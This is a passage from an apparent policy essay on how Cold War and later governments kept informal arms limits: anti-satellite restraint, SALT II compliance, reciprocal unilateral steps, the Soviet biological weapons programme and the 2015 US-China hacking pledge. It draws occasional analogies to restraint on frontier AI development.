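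The political scientist James Clay Moltz argues that during the Cold War both superpowers gradually accepted limits on weapons in return for safe access to space. Bateman quotes his view that this restraint became "institutionalized" between 1962 and 1975. Moltz's account explains the toleration of spy satellites well, but it is less convincing for the 1980s, when the White House wanted to be free of the limits and Congress would not allow it.

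The best explanation for why the superpowers deployed so few anti-satellite weapons is their poor military value. They were expensive, could reach only some orbits, and duplicated what other weapons could do. Krepon points out that both sides could already attack satellites with nuclear missiles, missile defence interceptors, lasers or jammers. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concluded that it was impossible to ban the ability to attack satellites. Restraint left both sides with that ability, which may have helped it last, because a state that held back could still attack satellites by other means if its rival cheated. Restraint is harder for frontier AI because both Washington and Beijing expect it to be extremely useful, and a country that stopped developing it would have no older technology that could do the same job.

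Congress did more than anything else to stop American tests between 1985 and 1988, but its actions do not explain why the pause then lasted until 2007. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a more likely reason, since it removed the main American target and left the Russian space programme short of money.

Concern about debris explains little of the restraint during the Cold War. After Starfish Prime, both sides knew that nuclear explosions in space would damage their own satellites, and they banned such tests in 1963. But few worried about fragments from ordinary collisions until later. The US Air Force went ahead with its 1985 test despite objections from NASA scientists, and 14 years later a piece of the satellite passed within a mile of the International Space Station. Most governments have been more careful since 2007. The United States and India chose targets in low orbits, where debris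 falls to Earth sooner, and China's test in October 2026 reportedly left nothing that would endanger other spacecraft. Russia's 2021 test was the exception, and its debris crossed the orbits of at least 50 working Russian satellites and of a space station with Russian cosmonauts on board. Concern about debris has mostly changed how countries test these weapons and has not stopped them from building more.

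## How were the SALT II limits observed for seven years without ratification?

The SALT II treaty of 1979 never came into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union each said they would keep to its limits on long-range nuclear weapons as long as the other did. The treaty had exact numbers and pages of definitions, whereas the Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite weapons rested on a loosely worded promise. Both sides broadly kept to the limits until 28 November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded them by one aircraft. This was a political commitment rather than a silent understanding, and it limited what each side could have, which unwritten rules seldom did.

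### What the treaty capped

Negotiations on SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, began in November 1972. President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev settled the main numbers two years later, and President Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty set the same four ceilings for both countries, with each category contained in the next.

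| What counted | Ceiling for each country |
|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads | 820 |
| The above, plus submarine launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,200 |
| The above, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| All launchers for long-range missiles, and all heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 |

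Each government could choose its own mix within these ceilings. A country with the full 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles could have 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and would have to give up one missile launcher for each additional bomber.

The treaty counted launchers because spy satellites could see silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. To avoid arguments about individual missiles, the two sides agreed that once a country had tested a type with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Two other provisions later caused much of the trouble. One allowed each country only one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the other barred either from encrypting test data the other needed to check compliance.

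The treaty's ceilings on multiple-warhead launchers were higher than the number either country had. President Reagan complained in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that the treaty let both countries build up to 820 land-based launchers of this kind, when in 1979 the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. The limit for land and sea together was 1,200, while the United States had about 1,050 and the Soviet Union about 750.

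### Why the Senate never voted

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it, and three committees held hearings. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to delay the debate. The American Presidency Project's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Statement by the White House Press Secretary* (1980) shows that Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest. The Senate might have rejected the treaty anyway. A January 1980 press report in the CIA's archive describes a disagreement over whether the treaty was already moribund before the invasion.

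International law already gave both countries some obligations, since a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Carter went further in 1980, announcing that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did. Brezhnev made a similar statement.

Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign, but six weeks after he took office, the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviets showed the same restraint. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) recounts that officials argued over this promise for another year, and notes that it did not necessarily bind Congress or the courts. Reagan made the promise himself on 31 May 1982, in a speech at Arlington National Cemetery. He said the United States would not undercut existing agreements "so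 long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint" (Reagan Library, 1982), but did not specify which provisions he meant. The Soviet Union again agreed to abide by the treaty.

### One submarine, then two more

The United States did not reach a SALT II ceiling until 1985, when a new Trident submarine with 24 missiles was about to go to sea and would have taken the country over the ceiling of 1,200. On 10 June Reagan announced that the Navy would dismantle the Sam Rayburn, an older Poseidon submarine with 16 missiles, which he described as going "the extra mile" (Reagan Library, 1985). In return he wanted the Soviet Union to correct its violations, reverse its military build-up and negotiate seriously in Geneva. He would decide about later submarines case by case.

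Moscow accused Washington of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. The White House did not want to look bound by the treaty. Speakes said in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes* (1986) that the president had dismantled the submarine to give the Soviets more time, not to comply with an expired treaty. SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 even if the Senate had ratified it.

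The next Trident, the Nevada, was due to begin sea trials on 28 May 1986. The day before, Reagan announced that the Navy would scrap two more Poseidons, but this time he insisted that it was not a concession. He said the Navy had "long planned" to retire them when their reactor cores were exhausted, and that he would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. He added that the United States would in future base its forces on the Soviet threat, not on the SALT limits. It would stay within those limits only until late that year, when the Air Force equipped its 131st B-52 bomber for cruise missiles.

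By Reagan's own account, the United States complied for several months without giving anything up. A Soviet analyst counting submarines could not have told whether retiring them was a sacrifice. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese company trains a smaller AI model by choice or because it lacks chips. Reagan's explanation does not settle the question, because in 1985 he had a reason to make a retirement look generous, and in 1986 conservatives wanted him to abandon the treaty.

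Reagan offered a looser promise in place of the SALT ceilings: the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) or more ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided that the threat did not change significantly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* noted that the United States could still add ballistic missile warheads, because the Soviets had more, and that the promise did not cover weapons carried by bombers, in which the United States had a large lead. American officials repeated the offer at a special meeting with the Soviets in July. The Soviet reply was negative, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

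That autumn, government agencies studied what else might replace the SALT limits. In the study, which accompanies the *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard*, they "strongly preferred" unilateral statements to an agreement with Moscow, because the president could change them more easily and Congress would be less likely to claim a say. But without the treaty's definitions, counting weapons became a problem. The agencies agreed to say nothing in public about definitions, although some officials thought they needed their own rules for judging Soviet behaviour. The more ambitious options, such as having both sides dismantle launchers holding 500 warheads, would probably have required an understanding with the Soviets about what counted, which the treaty's negotiators had already worked out.

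### The 131st bomber

The United States could have stayed within the limits longer. Two weeks before the breach, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Again Delay Breaking SALT II Limits* (1986) reported that officials expected to postpone the bomber that would break them until 1987 and might scrap another submarine to offset it. Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association calculated that retiring two more Poseidon submarines would make room for 16 months of bomber conversions, because the two carried 32 missiles in total and the Air Force was converting about two bombers a month.

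Reagan's advisers discussed this on 25 November 1986. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show that the decision depended little on the submarines themselves. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that the Poseidons then due for overhaul were a different type from those already scrapped, but the note-taker added that he was wrong. Alton Keel, the acting national security adviser, pointed out that they were the same type and that the government would save $150 million by not overhauling them. Weinberger said that the Navy could not dismantle them for about a year, so the United States would have passed the limit for a time even if it had decided to scrap them.

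Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to be able to explain why the president had scrapped submarines in May and would keep similar ones in November. "That isn't easy to explain," said Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe still wanted to keep the submarines, which would provide at least six years of service after a 30-month overhaul. He called this a modest but important contribution, and Reagan remarked that he had never liked SALT.

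The next day Keel sent Reagan a plan for the announcement in a memorandum, since declassified, titled *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. Keel had crossed out Poindexter's name and written his own. He conceded that the date on which the bomber became operational was "somewhat arbitrary". The aircraft would make its first flight that Friday, with several days of testing still to come, but Keel proposed to treat its conversion as complete on Friday to avoid a clash with NATO meetings in December. He also recommended that the Pentagon make the announcement, so that it would look like the result of the May decision and not a major new one. Reagan approved the plan.

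Military urgency does not explain the timing, since Poindexter had told Reagan in an earlier memorandum that waiting until late in the year would bring no significant military penalty. Reagan wrote in his diary, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that the Soviets had regularly violated the agreement and that he had decided "to h—l with them we roll out the plane".

The 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November, without any of the missiles on board. It put the United States one over the combined limit of 1,320 on such bombers and multiple-warhead missile launchers, so the country must have had 1,190 of the launchers, ten below their separate limit of 1,200. The bomber had left its hangar days earlier, after which Soviet satellites could presumably have seen it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit,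 Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. Pentagon officials who wanted to abandon the treaty argued that the bomber counted once it left the hangar, while the White House counted it only on arrival at its base, so even an exact limit left some room for argument about when a country had crossed it.

### Moscow's answer

The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called the American decision a "major mistake". He did not retaliate in kind, and on 5 December his government said it would stay within the limits "for the time being".

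The deputy foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, explained this to journalists three days later. In a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive, he said one more bomber had not radically changed the strategic picture but might open the "floodgates" to further violations. He suggested the United States could still compensate for the bomber and return to the limits. If it continued to break them, the Soviet Union would take "the necessary measures".

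The Soviet response was more forgiving than tit for tat. Waiting put the Soviet Union at little military disadvantage, and restraint made it look like the more responsible power. Bessmertnykh spoke of something like an international vote of no confidence in American policy. In Washington, Senator Sam Nunn also thought Reagan had given Moscow a propaganda advantage.

At the same press conference, General Nikolai Chervov admitted that the Soviet Union had "rather more" delivery vehicles than the United States. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to reduce its total to an equal level, but it had never done so because the treaty had not entered into force. The Soviet promise to remain within the limits therefore did not cover the overall ceiling of 2,250.

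### Who had broken the rules first?

By then the two governments had been arguing about compliance for years. The clearest dispute over SALT II was about the SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile. The Soviet Union had declared the SS-24 as the one new type the treaty allowed, and said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13. A modernised missile could carry at most 5% more weight than the original. Gertz (1986) reported the US finding that the SS-25 carried 50% more and was a completely different missile. Weinberger counted 70 SS-25s in service by November 1986. Reagan called the SS-25 an irreversible violation, since nobody could undo its flight tests.

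The dispute over encryption was harder to settle. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements known as telemetry, which the other side can intercept. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry only when doing so impeded verification. Washington said the Soviets encrypted almost everything, but to prove a violation it might have had to reveal which signals it needed, and therefore what it could intercept.

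Reagan cited the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia as a reason to stop observing the SALT II limits, but the radar breached a different agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on a country's border and face outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said that it was for tracking objects in space, then offered to stop building it if the United States stopped modernising radars in Britain and Greenland. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, as Reagan had said.

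Holmes (1985), in *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, put the Soviet total at least 250 above the overall ceiling of 2,250. Crowe told the November meeting that the total had risen well above 2,504, the number Moscow had declared in 1979.

The Soviets replied that they had given up more. By their official count, they had dismantled 93 strategic weapons to stay within the treaty and the United States only 16, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II*. The American figure matches the 16 missile tubes on the Sam Rayburn. But as with Reagan's submarines, the Soviet figure does not show how many of the 93 were due for retirement anyway.

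Critics thought the treaty did little except legitimise a build-up. Soviet ballistic missile warheads had increased from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since 1979, mostly without breaking any limit. Holmes, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, argued that unconditional American compliance gave Moscow no incentive to comply. He also warned that by 1991 the United States would have to dismantle missiles with between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads, while the Soviets would lose only 558 missiles, 112 of them with multiple warheads. His comparison counts warheads on the American side but missiles on the Soviet side. If each of the 112 carried ten warheads and the rest carried one, the Soviets would lose 1,566 warheads, which is within the range he gave for American losses.

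Defenders replied that the limits constrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. The treaty limited the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, to ten warheads, and the Christian Science Monitor reported that without this limit Moscow could add more than 6,000 warheads that the United States could not match. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) pointed out that the Soviets were scrapping old weapons as they deployed new ones, but wrongly claimed that this kept them under the overall ceiling. The State Department and the Joint Chiefs had also favoured compliance.

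Reagan's own figures give the defenders some support. In May 1986 he complained that Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 limits. If the Soviet Union built almost to the limits and then stopped, it was probably paying attention to them.

### What kept the limits alive

The limits held in large part because they were written down. The number 1,320 is not a natural stopping point in the way that Schelling's "no gas" is. It became a stopping point because negotiators had spent years agreeing on it, and it remained one after the Senate shelved the treaty. Ratification would have made the number legally binding, but both sides already knew what the limit was.

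The numerical limits also covered things that each side could count. Washington and Moscow argued about the SS-25 and telemetry because the rules on them depended on what made a missile "new" or what impeded verification. They argued much less about how many launchers each side had. When the United States passed the limit of 1,320, both knew it within days. But the things that were easy to count were not always the most important, so both sides could add thousands of warheads while observing the limits on launchers.

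Compliance also required little sacrifice. For the first six years the United States had room under the ceilings, and it exceeded them only 14 months after the Navy took the Sam Rayburn out of service. Outside pressure helped too. The Soviet news agency Tass counted 52 senators and 221 members of the House who wanted Reagan to observe the treaty, and America's allies agreed with them.

Reagan abandoned the limits even though returning to them would have saved money. In November 1986 he could have made the breach temporary by retiring the two submarines, which would have cost $150 million less than overhauling them. He chose not to because he believed that the Soviets were cheating and no longer wanted the treaty to determine American forces. Since the promise had no legal force, he could end it by approving a memorandum.

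## When did matching unilateral steps work, and when did they collapse?

With SALT II, both governments had an agreed text to follow. A state can also start without one, by taking a step on its own and inviting its rival to match it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried this repeatedly. One attempt led to a treaty within two months. In another, the Soviet Union showed restraint for almost 19 months, but the United States declined to match it.

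### An arms race in reverse

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of the method in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. In an arms race, each threatening step provokes another. Osgood thought small conciliatory steps could similarly prompt conciliatory steps in return, and he wrote rules to protect the side that went first.

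The side that moves first keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to resist an attack. It announces each step in advance, invites a reply, and carries the step out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. The steps should be easy to check, and should vary in kind and place so they don't weaken the country too much in any one area. If the rival replies, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the first side continues for a considerable time with steps of about the same risk, whereas a tit-for-tat player would stop after one refusal. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, compared this to steadily pounding a nail, and admitted that most military men hated the idea.

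Osgood didn't want the first side to specify exactly what it expected in return. He thought that precise terms would sound like a demand, and that a rival would soften most if it replied voluntarily. But a vague invitation makes it easier to mistake a cautious reply for a refusal, as in Downs and Rocke's simulation.

Most governments have preferred to attach conditions to their unilateral steps. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, a Stanford report on reciprocal unilateral measures, found that all but one of the steps that drew a response between 1957 and 1972 were conditional on specific action by the other side. Conditions help leaders answer critics at home. Private talks usually came first, so leaders had some idea of how the other side would respond. Many of these "unilateral" steps were therefore closer to negotiated deals than they looked.

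### Quick to take, easy to reverse

The main advantage of matching unilateral steps is speed. When President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that he was withdrawing thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, Mikhail Gorbachev replied in eight days. The Russian parliament received the START II treaty on long-range weapons in June 1995 and still had not approved it in February 1998. A president can usually put weapons into storage without waiting for the Senate. The German political scientist Heinrich points out in *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism* that doing so also avoids months of argument over definitions.

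Like other informal limits, matching unilateral steps are quick to adopt but have vague terms, give neither side a right to inspect, and rest on a promise that a new leader can legally drop.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons, but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. The timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a series of tests while the United States was about to start its own. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through more tests before that date.

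The halt nearly failed in its first week. On 7 November 1958, Eisenhower reported that the Soviets were still testing, which released the United States from its offer (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*). He kept to the halt "for the time being" anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. Under strict tit-for-tat, the United States would have resumed testing, and the moratorium might have ended.

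Eisenhower then extended the moratorium by two months against the wishes of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which were uneasy because it held up research on compact weapons, according to Time. When it expired at the end of 1959, he loosened the commitment, declaring in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the country was free to test but would give notice first.

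Each side could detect most violations, but not all. In 1958 a conference of Eastern and Western scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The governments never built this network, because they could not agree on who would run it or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. By mid-1961 some American officials worried that Moscow was testing in secret.

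Moscow broke the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume testing. It carried out more than 40 tests in about two months. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and resumed atmospheric testing the following April. The Soviet Union pointed to France, which had never joined the moratorium and had begun testing in 1960. The Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin also said that his country could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had also wanted to resume testing.

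The Soviets' secret preparations for new tests angered Kennedy most. In a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), he said they had gone on for many months. Fourteen of the new tests were of weapons of about a megaton or more. By his figures, this raised the Soviet total in that class from 16 to 30, compared with 20 American tests before the moratorium. He said the United States could not protect itself by staying ready to test, because top scientists would not keep preparing for experiments that might never happen. He vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

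The moratorium stopped tests for almost three years, but a country could still prepare to be the first to resume them. A pause in training large AI models would have a similar gap, since researchers could keep designing the next model.

### Kennedy's halt of 1963

Fifteen months after that vow, Kennedy offered restraint without inspections after all. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He limited the risk by covering only atmospheric tests, which were the easiest to detect from abroad.

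Khrushchev called Kennedy's speech the best by a president since Roosevelt. Within days he announced that he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. He also accepted a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, which he had rejected until late that spring. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

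The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty succeeded partly because it left out underground tests and so avoided the hardest question, which was how many inspections to allow. Khrushchev had been willing to allow two or three a year, and Washington had asked for eight to ten. The US government began preparing larger underground tests in the same month it signed. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from superpower tests but did much less to slow weapons development.

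Neither side gave up much in its opening moves. Heinrich quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode the "Kennedy experiment". According to Etzioni, the United States had already carried out twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and had enough data for at least a year of analysis. The Soviet Union was probably planning to phase out the bombers anyway.

Supporters of GRIT often treat 1963 as its great success. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but the evidence is thin. Bidgood, an American arms control researcher, notes that a guide to Kennedy's papers lists the book twice, but one entry is for a copy that a man in Michigan had sent in. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had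 no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Kennedy's offer was also conditional, whereas Osgood would have continued for a while even if the Soviets had tested. The leaders had also exchanged secret messages beforehand. The episode shows that an easy, visible step can restart a stalled negotiation, which is a more modest claim than Osgood's.

By autumn the exchange of gestures had slowed. Etzioni thought Washington had begun to worry about raising too many hopes, with West Germany objecting and an election year approaching. The Soviets had also begun making their own offers, which Washington could not control but was under pressure to answer.

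### The production cuts of 1964

President Johnson and Khrushchev next applied the method to the production of material for nuclear weapons. On 20 April 1964, after private exchanges, they announced cuts on the same day. Johnson said that a new cut in enriched uranium production over four years would bring the total reduction to 40%, and that plutonium production would fall by 20%. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce production of uranium-235 for weapons over the next several years. Britain announced its own cuts the next day.

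The United States was far ahead and gave up little. Johnson had already announced some of the reductions in January, when he said that the country must not stockpile arms beyond its needs. Later that year the country stopped enriching uranium for weapons.

Nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell how far Khrushchev kept his side of the bargain. A satellite might show whether workers were still building a reactor, but not how much uranium an enrichment plant was producing for bombs, and Khrushchev had given no figure for the uranium cut. He fell from power in October 1964. The Soviet stockpile, about 5,000 warheads that year, kept growing for two decades, so whatever Moscow did in 1964 did not limit the number of its weapons for long.

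Around the same time, the two governments trimmed their military budgets and withdrew about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from East and West Germany. Bunn and Holloway blame the end of this cooperation partly on Khrushchev's fall and partly on the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1965. The production cuts never had a clear end like the resumption of testing in 1961, because there was no way to measure compliance and they could simply lapse.

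### When the rival does not want a deal

Gorbachev came closer than Kennedy to following Osgood's rules. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. He extended the halt several times while the Americans kept testing. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington refused to join, saying the Soviets were ahead in testing. A Soviet news agency claimed the real reason was Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

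Detecting tests was not the main obstacle. Instruments abroad could pick up all but the smaller explosions, and in 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists from an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The halt put Soviet weapons designers at a disadvantage, because they had to wait while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Gorbachev ended the halt after the first American test of 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

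Reagan's government did not want a test ban, so Soviet restraint gave it no reason to stop. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, describes a similar problem in 1955, when the two sides seemed close to a disarmament treaty. Declassified documents later showed that the United States had not favoured an agreement. Game theorists call this situation deadlock, meaning that at least one side would rather race than have both hold back. Neither GRIT nor tit for tat can resolve a deadlock, because the refusal does not come from mistrust or fear of cheating. Evangelista thought the explanation lay in domestic politics.

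A change in domestic politics can also end a deadlock. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear testing, this time for a year. His offer was much the same as in 1985, but the Cold War was over and Congress no longer saw the same need for new weapons. It responded in 1992 with a law that restricted American tests and set a date for ending them, and President Clinton then extended the American halt. China and France stopped testing in 1996, when all five established nuclear powers signed a treaty banning every nuclear test, although it has not come into force.

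Gorbachev had more success with tanks and troops. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals were larger than any NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks, and he demanded nothing in return. Bunn and Holloway judge that this step had more important long-term results than any other they studied. Gorbachev gave up an advantage that had frightened Western Europe for decades, and anyone could see whether the tanks had left. NATO dropped plans for a new short-range nuclear missile in Germany and sped up the talks on conventional forces.

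Soviet generals complained that the West had given too little in return. Many of those who thought Gorbachev had mismanaged the withdrawal supported the coup against him in August 1991. Osgood's rules keep a country from taking too much military risk, but they don't protect its leader from opponents at home.

### The withdrawals of 1991–92

The failed coup created a new danger that Moscow would lose control of the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons scattered across Soviet republics that were about to become independent. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would bring home its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles from abroad, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store over 1,000 others. He kept a few hundred bombs for aircraft in Western Europe. He suggested that the Soviets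 do the same but did not make his own steps depend on it.

Gorbachev's reply on 5 October went further. He promised to withdraw all short-range nuclear weapons from ships and regional bases, a total of more than 10,000, and to eliminate those of the ground forces. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed these pledges and added that Russia would eliminate a third of its short-range naval weapons and half of those for aircraft and air defence. By the middle of the year, the weapons had left the other former Soviet republics, and the United States had completed its own withdrawal.

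Critics said the two governments had only publicised what they would have done anyway. They were partly right, since nuclear artillery in Germany had little purpose once the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe. But the announcements helped both governments act within months. Moscow also had its own reasons to collect its weapons before it lost control of them, so the bargain needed little enforcement at first.

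Checking the rest of the pledges was harder. Outsiders could see that an army had left a country, but not whether a warhead in a Russian depot was waiting to be dismantled or used. In 2004 an American official, Stephen Rademaker, said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges were acts of goodwill, not obligations, and that Russia had carried out nearly all of them. From 2020 the US State Department formally accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges. The dispute centres on Russia's ground forces, which were supposed to have no nuclear weapons but have missiles that can carry them. By most outside estimates, Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads and the United States has roughly 200.

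Either country could also reverse its withdrawals without leaving a treaty. The last short-range Soviet weapons left Belarus in 1992, but in 2023 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had moved nuclear weapons there. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

The successes of 1988–92 came after relations had improved. Heinrich cites the psychologist Daniel Druckman, who argued that reciprocity is more a result of better relations than a cause. Between real enemies, any step large enough to draw a reply is likely to be too dangerous to take. The exchange of 1963 partly counters this argument, since it came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. But Bidgood notes another objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that a rival who responds honestly to small steps may still cheat when the stakes are higher.

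### The secret biological weapons programme

Biological weapons show that an exchange of restraint can fail badly even when a treaty follows. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them unconditionally and limited American work to defence. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stockpile. It gave up little of military value, because the weapons were unpredictable and its nuclear forces could deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also feared that further American work would help poorer countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

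In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. In the 1970s they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

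Legal force made little difference in these cases. Moscow violated the binding Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades, while Kennedy's informal halt to atmospheric nuclear tests held because a breach would have been easy to detect. A biological weapons laboratory is small and uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine maker, so Moscow could cheat in secret with little fear of a response.

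Because of the same secrecy, Soviet officials could not be sure that the United States had ended its own programme. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, American intelligence had added to their doubts by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he had believed in one until December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found that Nixon had ended the programme as he said he would.

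## What happened to the US–China understandings on hacking?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised, without a treaty, that neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. By mid-2016, security researchers were detecting far fewer Chinese intrusions. But in 2018 the United States accused China of breaking the promise, and Chinese hackers have since entered American power, water and telephone networks. Hacking was a difficult activity for the two countries to limit first, because hacking units, like biological weapons laboratories, are easy to hide.

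### What the two presidents promised

The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the pledge that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge was a political commitment with no stated penalty.

The 2015 agreement did not restrict ordinary spying. Each side could still hack the other's government departments for files or its defence companies for weapon designs. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that Chinese hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Even then, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, distinguished between collecting such information for the state and putting it to "nefarious" use (Porter 2017, *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence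 Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*).

This distinction suited Washington. In *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If so, only China had anything to stop, and Fearon's model suggests that the side with the worse deal will be the first to test it. The United States also could not retaliate in kind, because it had no programme of commercial theft to resume, whereas a country that stops testing nuclear weapons can start again if its rival cheats. Washington had to rely on other threats, such as action through the courts or the Treasury.

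The United States had been making such threats for more than a year. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time the department had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers and on those who profited from them. On 16 September, nine days before the pledge, he called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Newspapers were reporting that his officials had sanctions ready.

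Obama kept the sanctions in reserve after the deal. "Are words followed by actions?" he asked at the news conference. According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. That caveat and the word "knowingly" in the deal gave Beijing an easy way to disown any hackers who were caught.

The two governments agreed to hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline, an arrangement a little like the channel for AI incidents described in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* reports that the talks took place in December 2015 and June 2016, and that China said in August 2016 that the hotline was working. By then China had made a similar promise to Britain, and the G20 group of large economies had endorsed the same rule.

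### The fall in intrusions

The best evidence on whether China kept its word comes from FireEye, a private American security firm. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and it draws on the firm's breach investigations and data from its customers' networks. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group got into a network from outside. It found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

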